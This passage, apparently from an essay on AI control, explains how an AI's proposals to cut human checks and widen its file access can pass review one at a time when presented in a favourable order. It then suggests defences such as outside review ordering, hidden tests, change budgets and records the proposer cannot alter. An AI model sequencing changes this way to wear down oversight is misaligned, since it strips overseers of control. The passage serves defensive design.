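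The order of changes matters too. Suppose an AI assistant can read a company's files but not alter them, and staff check everything it does. One proposal would cut the checks to 1% of its actions, and another would let it alter files. A reviewer may reasonably approve fewer checks on an assistant that can only read. The reviewer may then approve the second proposal by relying on the original safety case, in which staff check every action. If the proposals came in the opposite order, the reviewer would be deciding whether to cut checks on an assistant that could already do damage, and the danger would be much more obvious.

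The five steps need some additions to deal with this. These additions are inferences from the earlier cases, not established practice:

- People outside the proposing system group the changes and decide the order of review.
- The proposer learns only whether a group passed, and never sees the final test.
- The change budget covers a period of time and the whole system, so splitting a proposal does not create a larger allowance.
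- The proposer cannot alter the lineage record, the tests, the triggers or the budget.
- Updates stop when the number awaiting review exceeds what the reviewers can handle.

Other AI systems could help with the reviews, for instance by searching for pairs of changes that affect the same assumption. But if they descend from the model that proposed the changes, or were trained on the same data, they may overlook the same problems it did. People would still have to compare the current system with the last fully assessed one, using tests that the proposing model did not write and could not see.
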